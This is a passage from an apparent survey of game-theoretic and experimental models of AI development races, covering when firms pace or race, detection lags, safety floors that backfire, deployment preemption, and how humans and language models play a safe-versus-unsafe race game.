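Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for the ceiling extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops at the ceiling leaves one fewer in the race, and the last one has no reason to continue. But the level of the ceiling depends on the number of firms. In the contest with γ = 1, a tied firm has a marginal log profit of 0.3 + (1 − 1/n) with n firms, so the ceiling rises from 3.47 with two firms to 3.94 with three and 4.26 with five. The probability of disaster at the ceiling rises from 78% to 85% and 89%.

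The number of firms matters far more in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), where laboratories choose how intensively to do research. Two laboratories choose a research share of 11%, three choose 50%, and four or five choose 95%, the highest share allowed. The 50% figure is an assumption used to calibrate the model, but the steep rise around it is a reason not to apply conclusions about two firms to an industry with more.

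Additional firms also weaken the case for stopping first when news of a stop spreads slowly, because the danger lasts until every rival has noticed. If two rivals find out independently, this takes on average 1.5 times the mean delay for a single rival, and the danger ends only if both are rational.

If the firms differ, the more eager one sets the limit. Suppose the second firm's prize grows at 0.5 instead of 0.3. In a tie, it wants to continue until 4.02, so it would no longer stop at once if the first firm stopped at 3.47. The backward argument then works only from 4.02. A regulator who persuaded the more cautious firm of the danger would not lower this limit.

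### Other kinds of risk and the option to restart

The hazard in this race depends only on the frontier and ends when development ends. If it also depended on how many firms were near the frontier, a firm that stopped would make racing safer for its rival. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that this could encourage the rival to continue. For example, if the hazard halves when only one firm is advancing and one firm stops at 3.47 in the contest, its rival continues to 4.40.

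If the technology remains dangerous after development ends, stopping no longer removes the existing hazard and only prevents it from growing. A firm whose rival has stopped then continues as long as its marginal log profit exceeds λ′/(r + λ), where r is the discount rate, λ is the hazard, and λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rises with technology. A uniformly higher hazard now prolongs the race, because firms already facing severe danger have less future profit to protect. In the contest, with a discount rate of 0.1, λ′/(r + λ) cannot exceed 0.4, while tied firms have a marginal log profit of 0.8, so the ceiling disappears.

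The assumption that stopping is final matters just as much. Fudenberg and Koh defend it by arguing that a firm may find it very expensive to rebuild its teams and infrastructure. This is plausible for a developer that closes its research programme, but much less so for one that suspends training for a few weeks. Once a firm has stopped for good, its rival can safely stop too, because the firm can never take advantage of the rival's restraint, but this guarantee is lost if the firm can restart.

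The ceiling no longer holds if firms can restart, because threats to resume racing can keep the race going beyond it. Firms could also use these threats to hold each other at a level such as 1.01 in the contest, which no equilibrium reaches when stopping is final. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can adjust their speed, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing and restraint can both be equilibria under the same conditions.

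## An AI race in which developers can slow down and speed up

When stopping was final and profits took the form e^(αx_i − βx_j), one firm's decision to stop did not affect how far the other went. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* keeps this profit function but lets both firms change speed at any time. One firm's slowdown can then lead the other to slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the paper in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development. They ask when profit-seeking firms would hold back without government intervention.

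### A race against a moving threshold

Each firm i chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability A_i grows at that speed. A safety threshold, representing safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 whatever the firms do. A disaster cannot occur while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm is a distance D above it, a disaster occurs at hazard rate λ(D), which may jump at the threshold and never falls as D grows. A disaster ends both firms' profits. If the firms pause above the threshold, they therefore remain in danger until it catches up.

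Before a disaster, firm i earns exp(αA_i − βA_j), where A_i and A_j are the firms' capabilities and α is greater than β, and pays nothing for development. The cross partial of log profit is zero, but the cross partial of profit itself is −αβ times profit, so the firms' capabilities are substitutes in levels. With α = 2 and β = 1, an advance from 0 to 0.1 multiplies a firm's profit by 1.22 whatever its rival's capability, but it adds 0.221 if the rival is at 0 and only 0.200 if the rival is at 0.1.

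The hazard creates some complementarity because it depends only on the more capable firm, so holding back makes a firm safer only if its rival holds back too. But this effect can be too weak to change either firm's behaviour. Suppose the discount rate r is 3, g is 0.5, and the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold. Two firms start at the threshold, and each commits to a fixed schedule, either racing forever or pacing, which means advancing at speed g. The table gives a firm's expected payoff per unit of its initial profit.

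| Own schedule | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| Race | 0.417 | 0.345 |

A firm gains more from racing if its rival races (0.088) than if its rival paces (0.017), but it gains in both cases. Both firms therefore race and each earn 0.345, although each would earn 0.400 if both paced. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing is the best reply to any fixed path of the rival's capability if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. A firm that gives up one unit of capability loses α in log profit. Since a racing firm moves away from the threshold at speed 1 − g, giving up that unit shortens its time at the maximum hazard by at most 1/(1 − g), which is not enough to compensate.

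In this range, then, firms hold back only if each expects the other to respond to what it does.

### Racing, pacing and the hazard between them

Fudenberg and Koh study two pairs of Markov rules, which they call profiles. In the racing profile, both firms race in every state. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the firm ahead plays its best reply. Firms that are level race if they are below the threshold, pace if they are on it, pause if they are slightly above it, and race if they are too far above it.

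Which profile is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as the actual hazard does. If R is the value of joint racing from a tie on the threshold, the effective hazard is

1/R − (r − α + β).

With a constant hazard above the threshold, it is simply that constant. The main theorem compares it with two cutoffs.

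| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff comes from the value a firm can guarantee itself by racing, even if its rival does not. The racing firm sets the frontier, so it faces the same danger as if both firms raced, and its profit is at least as high because its rival cannot be more capable. Racing therefore guarantees it at least R, the value when both firms race. Permanent joint pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), which is less than R below the lower cutoff, so no Markov perfect equilibrium there can keep equally capable firms on the threshold forever.

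The upper cutoff comes from the case of a leader on the threshold whose rival always races. If the leader paces for a moment, it avoids the hazard but loses some of its lead. Above the upper cutoff, the safety is worth more than the lead it gives up, so the leader departs from the racing profile. The theorem covers only these two profiles and does not rule out other equilibria at high hazards.

The cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β. When both firms slow down, each loses some growth but is also harmed less by its rival's growth, so its net loss is proportional to α − β. A firm that slows down alone gets no such reduction in harm, so its loss is proportional to α. If rivals did not harm each other, β would be zero and the range with two equilibria would shrink to a point.

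### One slowdown with two outcomes

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so racing and pacing are both equilibria at an effective hazard of 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it paces at 0.5 while its rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's payoff then depends on what the rival does next.

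| Leader's choice | Rival always races | Rival paces after catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Race now | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |
| Pace until the rival catches up | 0.3396 | 0.3699 |

If the leader slows down against a rival that always races, it gets a short period of safety and permanently loses its lead, so it does better to race at once. If the rival will pace after catching up, slowing down leads to permanent safety and is worth more to the leader than racing.

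The follower races during the first 0.2 units of time in both cases. A government that persuaded the leader to slow down would therefore see the follower race at first, and could not tell from this whether the slowdown would spread or fail. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower's racing helps sustain the slowdown, because the leader loses less by waiting if the firms are level sooner. If the follower took longer to catch up, the leader might stop waiting and race.

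### How responses change with the state

If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, the pacing profile in this example prescribes the following speeds.

| State | Firm ahead | Firm behind |
|---|---|---|
| Level, below the threshold | 1 | 1 |
| Level, on the threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Level, up to 0.062 above the threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Level, more than 0.062 above the threshold | 1 | 1 |
| One firm ahead by up to 0.293, leader on the threshold | 0.5 | 1 |
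| One firm ahead by more than 0.293, leader on the threshold | 1 | 1 |

A firm's speed can rise or fall as its own capability or its rival's increases, so this is not a monotone Markov equilibrium. For example, a firm on the threshold races while its rival is far behind, paces when the rival is close behind or level, and races again once the rival is ahead. The firms' speeds are therefore neither strategic complements throughout the race nor strategic substitutes throughout.

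They still make restraint possible between level firms. If one firm tries to pull away, the other immediately races after it, so no lead opens. The first firm then earns 0.345, the same as in joint racing, which is less than the 0.400 it earns by staying on the threshold. It would earn 0.417 by pulling away from a rival that stuck to a pacing schedule.

In this model, a leader more than 0.293 ahead would have to wait so long for joint pacing that it prefers to race forever, whereas in the race of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman a wide lead let the leader choose more safety. In the pacing equilibrium, a government could therefore slow the race by helping the follower catch up, though in Grossman and Shapiro's two-phase patent race such help made both firms work harder. If the hazard exceeds the upper cutoff, however, a leader on the threshold waits for its rival no matter how wide the lead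 is.

Whether the firms slow down also depends on timing. If level firms start at the threshold and race, they are 0.062 above it after 0.124 units of time. Beyond that point, both prefer to keep racing, because waiting for the threshold to catch up would expose them to the hazard for too long. The pacing profile is still an equilibrium, but it no longer leads to a slowdown.

A leader above the threshold may also race for a while before it waits. Fudenberg and Koh find this with g = 0.9 and a hazard of 4.8D. The leader moves further into danger, then pauses until its rival catches up, and both firms then pause until the threshold reaches them. With a constant hazard, a leader that waits at all does so immediately.

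### Safety progress, danger and patience

Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress, a higher hazard or a lower discount rate can only widen the range in which pacing is an equilibrium and narrow the range in which racing is one.

Faster safety progress means that firms give up less growth by pacing. It also makes racing less dangerous, which encourages racing, but the first effect is larger because Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard is concave above the threshold. With a constant hazard of 0.9, only racing is an equilibrium if g is below 0.1, both are equilibria if g is between 0.1 and 0.55, and only pacing is an equilibrium if g is above 0.55.

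However, faster safety research does not always eliminate the racing equilibrium. Suppose the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises gradually, as 3D. If g is nearly 1, a racing firm stays close to the threshold for a long time and faces little danger there, so racing remains an equilibrium no matter how close g comes to 1. The benefit of faster safety research depends on whether danger appears suddenly at the threshold or builds up slowly beyond it.

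Patience also affects the cutoffs because the hazard rises gradually. The hazard is highest late in a race, and late hazards matter more to firms that discount the future less. With a constant hazard, the cutoffs do not depend on the discount rate.

The result on higher hazards means that safety research can backfire, as it could when stopping was final. Research that raises the threshold faster helps pacing, but reducing the danger of being above the threshold can end it. If a discovery halved the hazard in the example from 0.9 to 0.45, the effective hazard would fall below the lower cutoff of 0.5. Firms that had been pacing with no risk of disaster would start to race, with a 36% chance of disaster in the first unit of time.

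### Threats that depend on the past

Firms could also base their choices on who broke a promise, which Markov rules don't allow. The simplest such arrangement is a trigger, under which both firms pace until either one stops, and then both race forever.

If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the threat of racing is credible. Fudenberg and Koh show that permanent joint pacing is then an outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if, at every capability level the firms will pass through, each firm values continued pacing at least as highly as mutual racing. The result extends beyond the exponential profit function, provided that a firm's profit grows by a proportion of at least α per unit of its own capability and does not rise with its rival's capability. It holds whether capabilities are complements or substitutes in profit, because the race that would follow deters a firm that would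 like to run ahead.

With exponential profits, the condition is again that the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Firms that use memory therefore cannot pace at a lower hazard than firms that follow Markov rules.

Firms can also cooperate in other ways, some of them dangerous. If they are patient enough, they can take turns, with one racing while the other waits. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 1.2 and a constant hazard of 0.7, pacing is worth 1.43 to each firm and taking turns is worth more than 5. Taking turns is worth more because the exponential profit function makes a large lead so valuable that each firm will wait for its own. But the first turn takes the frontier above the threshold, so a regulator should not assume that firms which cooperate on speed will do so safely.

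Heavy discounting removes this option. When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and the discount rate r plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), both developers race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts from a tie on the threshold. This condition is demanding, since with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the discount rate would have to be above 4.5.

When r is greater than α and g is greater than one half, Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date. This bound holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

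1. A firm can always secure the racing value R. It may be able to secure more by pausing, because its rival then has its own reasons to bring the frontier back to the threshold, and this protects both firms.

2. A better guarantee at a later tie improves what a firm can secure at an earlier one. Repeating the argument gives a minimum payoff for each firm.

3. Danger reduces the firms' total profits. An equilibrium with too much danger could not pay both firms their minimum.

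The bound may rule out very little. For example, with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.6 and a constant hazard of 0.7, pausing does not improve on the racing guarantee, and the bound is no lower than the probability of disaster when both firms race forever.

### When firms hide their progress

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's capability at every moment. But AI companies develop models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that a new capability becomes visible, earns profit and creates danger only after a fixed lag L.

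A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can now race for L units of time before its rival finds out. Even if the rival then races forever, the firm keeps a lead of (1 − g)L. If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β) and the hazard never reaches (1 − g)α, joint pacing is an equilibrium as long as the lag L is at most a critical length L*. The next table applies their formula to the running example with different constant hazards.

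| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm wants to pace even if its rival would never react, so it does not matter when the rival finds out. At lower hazards, only the prospect of a race deters a firm from running ahead, and if the rival takes a long time to find out, that prospect is too remote to deter it.

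Joint racing is an equilibrium at every hazard and every lag. A firm that starts level with a racing rival cannot get ahead of it, so slowing down would reduce its profit without lowering the frontier. This is consistent with the earlier result that racing stops being an equilibrium at high hazards, because with lags Fudenberg and Koh use Nash equilibrium, which does not require a firm to act optimally in states that never arise, such as those where it leads.

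Firms could therefore benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, which assesses frontier AI models. A shorter detection lag never makes pacing harder in this race, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found in *Racing to Ruin* that slightly faster detection could prevent an early stop when each firm doubted its rival's rationality. The assumption that undeployed models create no danger is questionable because developers already use powerful models internally. If those models are dangerous, a secret advance exposes both firms to the danger before either profits from it, which would make cheating less attractive but more harmful when it occurred.

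The critical lag is also constant, because a firm can never develop faster than speed 1. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, drops this assumption in a model of an agreement between two countries to pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. In his example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up secretly at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later. Monitoring becomes too expensive once that time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents any agreement. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that inspections that are adequate at the start of a slowdown may need to become faster or cheaper for the slowdown to last.

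### Safety that firms produce and races with more rivals

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threshold rises at the same speed whether firms race, pace or pause. But much safety research takes place inside AI companies, and some of it requires their most advanced models. If pacing slowed this research, pacing could stop being an equilibrium. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, this happens if pacing causes g to fall from 0.5 to below 0.1.

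*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models safety as a stock of knowledge that laboratories build through research and that lowers the hazard at every capability level. When this research becomes 25% more productive, racing laboratories raise the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50% to 61%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%, but it would have fallen to 63% if the laboratories had not sped up. Fudenberg and Koh's result that safety progress favours restraint does not hold in this model, because safety knowledge works like a lower hazard rather than a higher threshold.

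The restriction to two firms may matter even more. The trigger can be extended to three firms by assuming that each rival reduces a firm's profit at rate β. Mutual racing becomes less rewarding, and the hazard needed for pacing falls from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)(α − 2β), provided that every firm immediately sees every departure. But a third firm may also change how profits depend on a lead, and in the one-shot race of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, adding firms increased speed.

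The number of laboratories in a race can determine whether rivals respond to a slowdown by slowing down or speeding up. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each laboratory competes for a prize but also has a business that is worth something without it. Suppose that n laboratories are racing equally fast and one of them slows down slightly. The others slow down too if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times that business, and speed up if it is worth less. With two laboratories this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times the business for the others to slow down, and with four, more than 8 times. A model with two laboratories could therefore predict that a slowdown will spread when the rivals in an industry of three or four would actually speed up.

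## Safety effort and safety rules in AI races with several rounds

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms choose how fast to advance, and the safety threshold rises whatever they do. In other models, developers choose how careful to be at each step, or a regulator sets a minimum. Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race model suggests that rivals match each other's precautions, that a minimum safety level for the follower helps the leader, and that a wider lead increases safety. Each of these predictions holds in some multi-round models and fails in others.

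### A race with safe and unsafe moves

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players choose at the same time between safe development, which advances their company by 1 step, and unsafe development, which advances it by 1.5. The race has a 0.2 chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end wins 100 points, or each gets 50 if they tie.

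Players also earn a little in every round. Two safe players earn 1 each and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe player earns 0.6.

A player's unsafe moves endanger only that player, and only if it wins or ties. Its risk of a setback is the share of its moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A setback takes everything the player has earned, while a loser always keeps its earnings from the rounds.

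An unsafe move gains a player 1.4 points in the current round whatever the rival does, so the stage payoffs contain no complementarity. The complementarity comes from the prize and the setback. Suppose each player has to make the same kind of move in every round, and let m be the maximum risk. The expected payoffs are then as follows.

| Own moves | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
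| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6(1 − m) | 68(1 − m) |

Before accounting for setbacks, an unsafe rival lowers a player's payoff by 53.6 points, whether the player is safe or unsafe. But an unsafe player would have lost a fraction m of those points to setbacks anyway. The gain from being unsafe is therefore 53.6m points larger when the rival is also unsafe, so the two players' precautions are strategic complements whenever m is positive.

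Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that both players playing unsafe is an equilibrium if m is at most about 0.921, and both playing safe is an equilibrium if m is at least about 0.515. Between these values both outcomes are equilibria, as in the game of normal and crash programmes. Whenever m exceeds 0.132, both players do better if they both play safe than if they both play unsafe.

The safe equilibrium disappears if players can change their moves during the race. Against a rival that always plays safe, a player can take one risk in the first round and play safe from then on, which keeps it half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with m = 0.9, that player has a 10% risk of a setback and expects about 99 points instead of 59.

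Fernández Domingos and Han compare four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one after starting safe and the other after starting unsafe. Always playing safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three maximum risks. When the maximum risk is 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy. A copier that meets an always-unsafe rival stays half a step behind and earns 16.6 points in nine rounds. A player that matched the rival from the start would expect to earn 6.8, because it would share the prize and the risk.

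If a rule requires one company to make only safe moves, its rival's best reply at a maximum risk of 60% or 90% is to make exactly one unsafe move. The rival becomes safer, as one-shot complementarity implies, but the regulated company loses the race. A wider lead could also increase safety here, because a player that is two steps ahead can make safe moves for three rounds and still be in front, even if its rival makes an unsafe move every time.

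### What the players did

The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs and 2,888 decisions from the second round on. Players chose unsafe development in 64.0% of cases at a maximum risk of 10%, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would act more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). They added the 10% group later, and it differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation. Players' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict their moves.

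The null result is less surprising given that 60% and 90% both lie in the range where always-safe and always-unsafe play are equilibria, whereas at 10% only always-unsafe play is. An evolutionary model with the four strategies fits the data less well. When players strongly favour the strategies with the highest payoffs, the model predicts that unsafe play almost vanishes at 90%. It comes close to the data only when payoffs have very little influence on which strategies spread.

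The findings about leaders and followers come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after these null results. The next table gives estimates from the fullest of these analyses, which also controls for a player's first move. The last column shows what each estimate implies for a player that would otherwise choose the unsafe move half the time.

| Circumstance | Change in log-odds of an unsafe move | Resulting probability |
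|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe, own was safe | +0.61 | 65% |
| One step further ahead, both last moves were safe | −0.30 | 43% |
| One step further ahead, only own last move was unsafe | +0.17 | 54% |
| One step further ahead, both last moves were unsafe | +0.21 | 55% |

The first row fits the idea that precautions are complements from one round to the next. The other rows give much less support to the paper's title. Leaders were more careful than followers after both players had made safe moves, but this estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048) and is not significant if the analysis ignores first moves (p = 0.11). After taking a risk themselves, leaders were if anything slightly more likely than followers to take another. Averaged over these histories, position has no clear effect. The effect of position is hard to isolate partly because players who take risks get ahead,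 so the leaders include many people who take risks often.

Even the response to rivals is uncertain. The estimate falls from 0.61 to 0.28 (p = 0.057) in a model that gives each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe play, so some of the apparent matching may come from pairs in which both players took many risks from the start. The experiment did not assign rivals' moves or leads at random, so it cannot show how much safer a player would become if a government made its rival safer or protected its lead.

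### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player race and compared them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe moves 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

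GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average, but different information predicts its choices. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each player's choices and measured how much each piece of information contributed to predicting them. The rival's last move accounts for 48% of the total for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. It accounts for 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, although Sonnet takes far fewer risks than people. For GPT-5-nano, the gap in progress contributes most. Claude Opus 5 took a risk in nearly every decision at a maximum risk of 10% and in almost none at 90%, so it responded to the private danger much more sharply than people did.

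Responses to a lead also vary. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves in 20% of its decisions when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, the model made unsafe moves more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal is the same mechanical effect as in the human data, because a model that often takes risks tends to take the lead.

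It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. In an audit, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race and 17% of those that required calculating expected payoffs. The audit did not cover the seven models in the comparison. The seven models' moves are poor evidence of how companies would respond to a subsidy or a rule, since even rewording the prompt could change a model's strategy.

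### A safety floor that lowers safety

A regulator might require safety directly instead of relying on rivals to match each other's safety effort. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that such a rule can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. The two companies in their model are partners in a supply chain rather than rivals. A general-purpose producer builds an AI system, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine.

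The game proceeds in this order.

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the producer, the specialist or both.

2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.

3. The producer brings the system to safety level β₀ at a cost of c₀β₀².

4. The specialist raises it to β₁ at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)², and the product earns rβ₁.

Either company can also walk away, and then both get nothing. In this simple version, customers pay for safety, so both companies have some reason to provide it.

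Suppose c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the producer contributes 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25. Each extra unit of safety brings in the same revenue, so the specialist would add the same amount whatever the producer had done, which means their efforts are neither complements nor substitutes.

A binding floor on the specialist changes this. To reach the floor, the specialist must add every unit that the producer leaves out, so its effort becomes a one-for-one substitute for the producer's. The producer moves first, so it can exploit this.

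| Rule | Producer's contribution | Specialist's contribution | Final safety | Producer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Producer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

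In the second row, the producer gives up some revenue because the final product is less safe, but it saves the whole cost of its own safety work. This is worthwhile for any floor between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the producer would lose too much revenue by relying on the specialist, so it carries on as before. Above 0.5, the floor raises safety, but the producer contributes only enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing.

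Laufer and colleagues prove that for every fixed revenue split that gives both companies a share, some safety floor below the unregulated level backfires. They also find the same effect in numerical examples where companies invest in performance as well as safety.

Safety floors on both companies solve the problem in the last row of the table. Without them, each company ignores the revenue that its safety work brings to the other, so both do too little. Neither can trust a promise to do more, because the specialist would gain by cutting its contribution once the producer had made its own. The floors make these promises binding, which leaves both companies safer and better off.

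A subsidy works differently from a floor here. If it halved the specialist's cost and no floor applied, the specialist would add 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the producer would still contribute 0.25. Safety would rise, but only through the specialist's effort, whereas one-shot complementarity predicts that the producer would also contribute more.

In the race of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a minimum safety level for the second team allowed the leader to add the same amount of safety to its own project. The outcomes differ because those teams build separate systems, whereas the producer and the specialist contribute to one. A minimum could also backfire among rivals if a regulator set it for something they provide jointly, such as a shared programme of safety tests.

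### When waiting makes deployment safer

Developers can also improve safety by waiting, if they use the time to learn, but international rivalry may make them unwilling to wait. Fernández Domingos and Han place *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) among the models in which uncertainty, information and competition between states can lead to risky deployment or too little investment in safety.

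In the May 2026 draft of Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two players compete to deploy AGI first, and longer safety research makes deployment more likely to be safe. After research lasting τ, deployment is safe with probability π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. Safe deployment is worth V to the player who deploys first and, in the simplest case, nothing to the other. If deployment is unsafe, each player loses D. The player who deploys first also pays I to deploy.

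The first player to deploy expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the second expects −(1 − π)D. The difference, πV − I, does not depend on D, so a player that expects its rival to deploy if it does not will deploy first once V exceeds I/π, however bad a disaster would be. But deploying first has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

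For example, if I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 10, the thresholds are 2 and 12. At V = 6, deploying first is worth −3 and letting the rival deploy is worth −5, so each player wants to be first. If D doubles to 20, the first threshold stays at 2 and the second rises to 22.

Both players would prefer the payoff of 0 that they would get if neither deployed. The comparison leaves out this possibility because it assumes the rival will deploy. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can make its rival stop too, the size of the danger does affect how far firms go. Tan also derives the thresholds from payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting to later research. His result therefore describes players who already expect the other not to wait, but it does not show that they must expect this.

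In the model, one player's safety affects when the other deploys. If the players differ in safety, the gain from going first becomes π_own V − I + D(π_own − π_rival). With I = 1 and D = 10, a player deploys at the following values of V.

| Own probability of safe deployment | Rival's probability | Threshold for deploying first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
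| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.67 |

A safer rival makes a player more willing to wait, because letting the rival go first is less dangerous. Since players learn while they wait, one player's safety raises the other's, as in the one-shot race. But a subsidy that makes one player safer also gives that player a reason to hurry, to keep the less safe rival from deploying. If the subsidy improves both players' safety equally, both deploy slightly sooner.

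These probabilities are the players' beliefs, so each player can consider itself the safer of the two. When both do, both hurry, and they hurry more the worse they expect a disaster to be. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of several AI company heads, who have justified taking part in the race by pointing to less careful competitors.

In this setting, a wide lead helps if it guarantees that the rival cannot deploy soon. In the example with equal safety, the leader then has no reason to deploy before V reaches 12. A rule that temporarily bars one player from deploying would have the same effect on the other, so a safety floor for one player can make both wait here.

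Tan proposes making the first player liable for a disaster and giving the second player a share of the prize. In the example, either a liability of 20 or a share of about 45% would raise the threshold for deploying first from 2 to 22, where the players' joint expected payoff stops being negative. However, liability deters the first player only if it can be enforced, and Tan acknowledges that nobody could enforce it after an existential disaster.

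### Safety rules that leave speed alone

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, waiting also gives laboratories time to learn about safety. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later capability level by 64%. Laboratories still race because they discount the future, bear only part of the danger they create, and compete for a prize. The paper estimates how much each of these factors contributes to racing.

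In this calculation, a laboratory that considered only discounting would accept a month of delay if it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. With three laboratories, each counts only a third of the hazard it causes, so the required reduction rises to 0.75 points. When laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, a month of delay reduces the hazard by 8.3 points. If they still refuse to slow down, the contest for the prize must account for the 7.55-point difference.

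This figure depends on the assumed research share of one half, because the paper does not measure how strongly a lead affects the prize. If real laboratories raced more slowly, the contest would matter less.

How much the contest contributes to the risk of catastrophe also depends on which cause is removed first. Racing carries a 75% risk in the main scenario, and a common rule setting the best research share for all three laboratories would reduce it to 4.1%. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of this gap, but the average over both orders is 65%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, these figures fall to 69% and 44%.

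The model fixes safety effort at 5% of computing power, so it cannot show whether a laboratory would match a rival's precautions, only what would happen if a regulator required more of them. A rule that made every laboratory spend 25% on safety would lower the risk under racing from 75% to 53.6%, a far smaller reduction than under the common rule on research, because the reward for being first would remain. For the same reason, the model predicts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

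The model also gives a reason to doubt that wider leads make a race safer. If every laboratory immediately published its capability research, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. The laboratories would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule. The one-shot result depended on leads arising by luck, but in this model the chance of gaining a lead is the main reason to hurry. Actual open-source releases would have a weaker effect, because laboratories publish late and keep some findings private, and the releases may also help foreign rivals outside the arrangement.
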